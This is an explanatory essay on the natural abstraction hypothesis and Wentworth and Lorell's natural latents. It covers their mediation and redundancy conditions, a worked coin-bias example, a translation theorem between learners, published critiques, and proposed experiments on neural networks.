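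Convergence is harder to define because nobody has said exactly which learners it covers. Wentworth's working answer was systems with many parts, shaped by a gradual process such as evolution or training. Human compatibility is a further claim, since every AI system could learn the same summaries and people might still have no words for them.

### Mediation and redundancy

The current mathematical version comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. It starts with data in at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the states of two distant regions of a gas. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain the data but does not observe directly. The latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

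Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by observing the other. Redundancy means that either part alone determines Λ, through a function f₁ or f₂. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. Measuring either region is enough to find the temperature, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by observing those in the other.

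Mediation requires the latent to include everything the parts share, while redundancy limits it to what each part reveals on its own. Suppose two raffle tickets always have the same colour but independent numbers. Their colour is a natural latent. Adding the first ticket's number would violate redundancy, and leaving out the colour would violate mediation.

Exact natural latents exist only when the parts are linked this neatly, through a quantity on which they always agree. If every combination of X₁ and X₂ is possible, the only exact natural latent is a trivial one, and it exists only when the parts are independent. Useful cases are therefore nearly always approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With two parts, the errors are

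mediation error = I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

redundancy error = H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), whichever is larger

The first is the information one part still gives about the other when Λ is known. The second is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part.

An earlier post from 2023, also titled *Natural Latents*, used a weaker kind of redundancy, in which the latent had to be recoverable after leaving out any one part. With two parts, this is the same as requiring each part to be enough by itself. With a thousand parts it is much less demanding, but the error bounds grow with the number of parts. Wentworth and Lorell now usually require each part to be enough by itself. They group small parts into large ones to make this realistic, since a single roll of a die reveals little about its bias but 500 rolls reveal a lot.

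### A coin with an unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximation with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually have the same majority, so either batch nearly determines that majority. Given the second batch, the uncertainty about the first batch's majority is 0.058 bits on average.

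A rough calculation shows where this number comes from. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03. The majority is therefore in real doubt only if the bias lies between about 0.47 and 0.53, which has a probability of 0.06. In that range the uncertainty is close to one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The majority is nearly redundant, but it is a poor mediator. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have close to 900 too, but we could not predict that from knowing only that most flips were heads. Under the same assumptions, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. The majority captures 0.94 bits, and the other 2.9 bits are its mediation error.

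We can do the same calculation for finer summaries of the first batch.

| Summary of the first batch | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which side won | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| Share of heads, in ten equal bands | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Exact number of heads | 0 | 6.1 |

Other bands of this kind do not get both errors much below 0.6 bits. Longer batches don't help either, because although they reveal the bias more precisely, they also share finer details of it. The errors do, however, become a smaller fraction of everything the batches share. The bias of a coin or die is a standard example of a natural latent, but even here the conditions hold only approximately.

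The exact count of heads also fails the weaker condition from 2023. If ten flips contain six heads and nine of them contain five, the remaining flip must be heads. The flips are independent given the bias, but knowing the exact total makes them depend on one another, so a good summary has to round the total.

### Translating between two learners

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. It states when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

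The central step is to show that any latent that mediates between the parts must determine any latent that is redundant across them. Suppose Bob's latent mediates but doesn't determine Alice's redundant one. Then for some value of Bob's latent, Alice's could still take two values. We could find out which from X₁, and because X₂ also determines that value, we would learn something new about X₂. But once we know Bob's latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's.

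With approximation, the guarantee is

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med is the mediation error of Bob's latent and ε_red is the redundancy error of Alice's. If Alice tracks the majority in the coin example and Bob tracks the true bias, the first error is 0 and the second is 0.058. Bob's latent therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Since the first batch determines its own majority exactly, a more careful count of the errors reduces this to 0.058.

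The converse also holds. If Alice's latent is a mediator and is guaranteed to be a function of whatever mediator Bob uses, then it is a natural latent. Bob could use X₁, because once he knows X₁ he can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each part on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

Bob's latent may contain much more information than Alice's. But if both are natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information and differ only in how it is labeled.

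The theorem makes strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must divide the data into the same two parts and agree exactly on the probability of every outcome, and Bob's latent must account for nearly all the dependence between the parts. The error terms allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for differences between Alice's and Bob's predictions.

### The results it replaced

Wentworth's earlier *telephone theorem* concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the first variable cannot increase along the chain, so it eventually levels off, and in the limit whatever remains passes from link to link without loss. This captures the idea that only a few facts matter far away, but the theorem applies only at infinite distance. Wentworth also hoped to prove that systems with natural abstractions follow a simple family of probability distributions.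 That proof failed, and by 2023 he thought there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was wrong.

The 2025 theorem also replaced a weaker version. In a draft from March of that year, Wentworth and Lorell worked with *stochastic* natural latents. The parts each give the same information about such a latent, but they need not determine its value. For example, a bathroom's temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. If both signs always change at the same temperature, they give the same information about how warm the room is, but neither reveals the exact temperature. A *deterministic* latent would record only whether the room is above or below the temperature at which the signs change. In the post accompanying the new version, also titled *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call the older paper "mediocre", mainly because its guarantees for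 stochastic latents needed a confusing caveat throughout.

Moving to deterministic latents would lose generality if some systems had only stochastic ones. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", presented a proof in August 2025 that this cannot happen. One step was invalid and they could not repair it, although numerical searches in small cases suggested that the result was true. They announced a new proof in August 2026. The translation theorem does not depend on this result, which concerns how many systems the theorem covers.

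### The 2023 critique

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a critique of Wentworth's programme in 2023, after writing full proofs of some results he had only sketched. They thought that natural abstractions were worth studying but that the theorems supported few of the programme's main claims. Wentworth accepted much of the critique, and the 2025 paper answers some of their objections better than others.

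One objection was that the theory measures information and ignores how a learner stores it. Suppose one learner stores a number x and another stores f(x), where f is a cryptographic function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Both have the same information, but nobody could translate f(x) back into x. Wentworth agreed completely. The 2025 theorem still guarantees only that a translation exists, and finding it could take more computation than anyone has. The theorem also does not cover whether a linear probe or some other simple tool can read the latent, which interpretability researchers need to know.

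They also objected that the answer depends on how one divides the system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, and the parts are their two positions, each position reveals the side. If the parts are the particles' midpoint and the gap between them, the shared information can disappear, although both descriptions are common in physics. Wentworth replied that physical influences pass between neighbouring places, which gives a physical reason to divide the system into local regions. Jenner was not convinced, because the centre of mass is also a reasonable variable. The 2025 paper deals with the problem by assuming that both learners agree on a division. That may be reasonable for a gas, but it is less clear what the regions would be in a legal argument or a computer program.

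The reliance on infinite limits was another weakness. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory that covers only what survives at infinite distance would leave the speed out. The new error terms largely solve this, because they apply to finite systems. A researcher still has to choose the scale, and that choice determines whether the gear's speed is a natural latent.

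Chan, Lang and Jenner also disputed Wentworth's statement that one part of the hypothesis was close to proven. This part, abstractability, is the claim that distant parts of the world share only low-dimensional summaries. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. The 2025 theorem leaves abstractability as an assumption about the world, because it describes what follows if a natural latent exists, and Wentworth and Lorell point out that many distributions have none.

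Their most serious complaint was the lack of experiments. Wentworth regards the hypothesis as ultimately empirical, and he developed the theory partly to make tests possible. In 2021 he repeatedly expressed optimism about running them soon, but two years later there had been no major test. He replied that he had done simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right theory quickly, not to produce evidence that would persuade others. This is a legitimate way to develop an idea, but other researchers could not assess the checks because they had not seen them.

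### Do the summaries match human concepts?

Human compatibility has received the least mathematical attention, and some ordinary concepts fit the conditions badly. A comment on the 2023 *Natural Latents* post gives the example of "human". People fall into overlapping groups, such as children and women, whose members resemble one another more than they resemble people in general. To make individuals independent, a latent would have to include facts about all these groups, far more than the everyday concept contains. The stronger redundancy condition makes the problem worse, since one person's body shows that people have two lungs but not what proportion of people are children.

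Numbers cause a different difficulty. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three objects, but no single one carries any information about "three". A defender of natural latents could look for the number in many groups of three things, but would then have to explain why the data should be divided that way.

The comment about the concept "human" also applies to the gas in a room that began with one side warmer than the other. The laws of motion preserve traces of that history in the exact positions and speeds of the molecules, so an observer with unlimited computing power could find connections between distant regions that temperature does not explain. Temperature mediates only for observers who cannot track those details. This makes the hypothesis more plausible for people and neural networks, which all have this limit, but it also means that the summaries depend partly on the observer.

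### Searching for natural latents in networks

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* develops one of several proposals for finding natural latents in data. A researcher replaces each part of a system with a random version that is consistent with all the other parts. In a gas, this would scramble the molecules but preserve the temperature. If the system has at least three parts and a natural latent in the stronger sense, the scrambled copy contains that latent. But the procedure requires the probability of each part given the others, which nobody knows exactly for natural images or text.

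According to *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, it is probably easier to search for a small latent that carries as much information as possible about each part. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a simple test for stochastic latents, looking for three variables in a dataset that each mediate between the other two. Others have proposed training a network to output variables that make its inputs independent, then comparing those variables with the quantities physicists use for the same system.

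Published results from trained networks are much harder to find than proposals. In an informal experiment, a researcher used a simplified version of the hypothesis to match features between image-generating networks trained on the same data. This method worked better than an earlier one but showed little about how the networks worked inside. The digit-recognition checks that Wentworth mentioned tested whether information survives at a distance, not whether the networks contained latents that meet the two conditions.

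*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports the closest recent experiment, which uses a related idea. Its method searches a network's activations for a simple causal model, without an expert proposing one first. The researchers applied it to a small network trained on a divisibility task and compared what it found with concepts that a correct solution might use. One concept matched strongly, with an average correlation of 0.80. On a related measure, two others scored 0.55 and 0.32, while control concepts scored at most 0.14.

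The researchers say these results are hard to interpret. A low score might mean that the method missed a concept, or that the network had learned a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. They recommend steering experiments to test whether changing the recovered factors changes the network's output. Even a complete success would not have tested natural latents, because a causal model of a network's computation does not have to mediate between parts of its data or be recoverable from each of them.

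The small size of the field may partly explain the lack of experiments. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full-time. Some of them are developing a related theory, Sam Eisenstat's *condensation*, which also gives conditions under which different learners will use the same latent variables. *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* compares the mathematics of the two. Having both theories would be more useful if they made different predictions that someone could test on a network.

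### Convergence as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' work on the growing similarity of large models as part of their motivation, along with the speed at which babies learn words and the human-interpretable features found in language models. They treat convergence as a fact to explain, so it cannot also count as a successful prediction of the hypothesis. Shared training data and similar designs would explain much of the same evidence.

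The similarity scores also don't measure what the theorem guarantees. Two latents can determine each other even if one arranges its values in a circle and the other scatters them at random. Under the theorem, models with the same natural latent could therefore have completely different neighbours and distances between its values, so neither a high score nor a low one tests the theorem. A vision model and a language model also observe different things, which breaks the assumption that both learners predict the same data.

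Networks trained on group arithmetic show how little the theorem can require. Let X₁ be the two numbers to be added and X₂ the correct answer. They share only the sum, which is therefore the natural latent. Every successful network computes the sum, as the theorem implies, but the theorem does not restrict which frequencies a network uses to compute it. Researchers were arguing about those frequencies when they asked whether the networks had learned the same thing.

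Critics have asked what would count against the hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the claim that a wide variety of systems should converge on the same abstractions. In the discussion that followed, some defenders took the hypothesis to be a claim about environments, so they did not count systems that fail to converge as evidence against it. On that reading, convergence between models cannot be evidence for it either.

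Researchers could still design a test that the hypothesis could fail. Wentworth and Lorell expect a learner to represent natural latents where it has to pass information through a narrow channel. A recurrent network has such a channel, because it stores all it keeps from earlier input in one vector. A transformer is less suitable, since it can use stored activations for every earlier token. Researchers could divide each sequence in advance into a first half and a second half and, without looking at any network, find a yes-or-no latent with small errors. They would then train recurrent networks of different designs to predict the second half from the first.

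The theorem gives a numerical bound for this experiment. If the latent's redundancy error is 0.01 bits and the network's vector has a mediation error of 0.02 bits, the vector leaves at most 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the latent, so the best guess from the vector would be wrong at most 2% of the time. The experiment could refute the hypothesis, though not the theorem. If good predictors of several designs contained the latent only in forms that no reasonably simple probe could read, they would not share an abstraction in any useful sense. Researchers would need to choose the type of probe beforehand and compare the results with those from untrained networks. If searches across many kinds of natural data rarely found any latent with small errors, that would count against abstractability.

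For ordinary language models, the bound is probably too loose to be useful. A network's mediation error is at most the gap between its prediction loss and the lowest possible loss, summed over the second half. If the network's loss exceeds that minimum by 0.01 bits per token, the bound over 1,000 tokens is 10 bits, which guarantees nothing about a one-bit latent. The first tests would therefore need artificial data, very good predictors or short sequences.

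### The comparison with efficient coding

Efficient coding was also a general principle for twenty years before Laughlin used it to predict the response curve of a cell in the fly's eye. Natural latents already have part of what that prediction needed. Given the statistics of two parts of the world, the conditions determine the latent up to its labels, and the theorem limits how much of the latent a learner can miss. In both theories, researchers must independently justify their assumptions, which are the noise and resource constraints in efficient coding, and the division into parts and the acceptable error for natural latents.

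Laughlin measured real data and tested the prediction that followed from it. Nobody seems to have taken the same step for natural latents, which would mean calculating a latent from a dataset and then looking for it in a network. Even then, the prediction would be less specific than Laughlin's, because it would specify what information a network must contain but not which direction, curve or group of neurons stores it. Karkada and colleagues' derivation of the circle of months does predict a shape, and it did not need the natural abstraction hypothesis.
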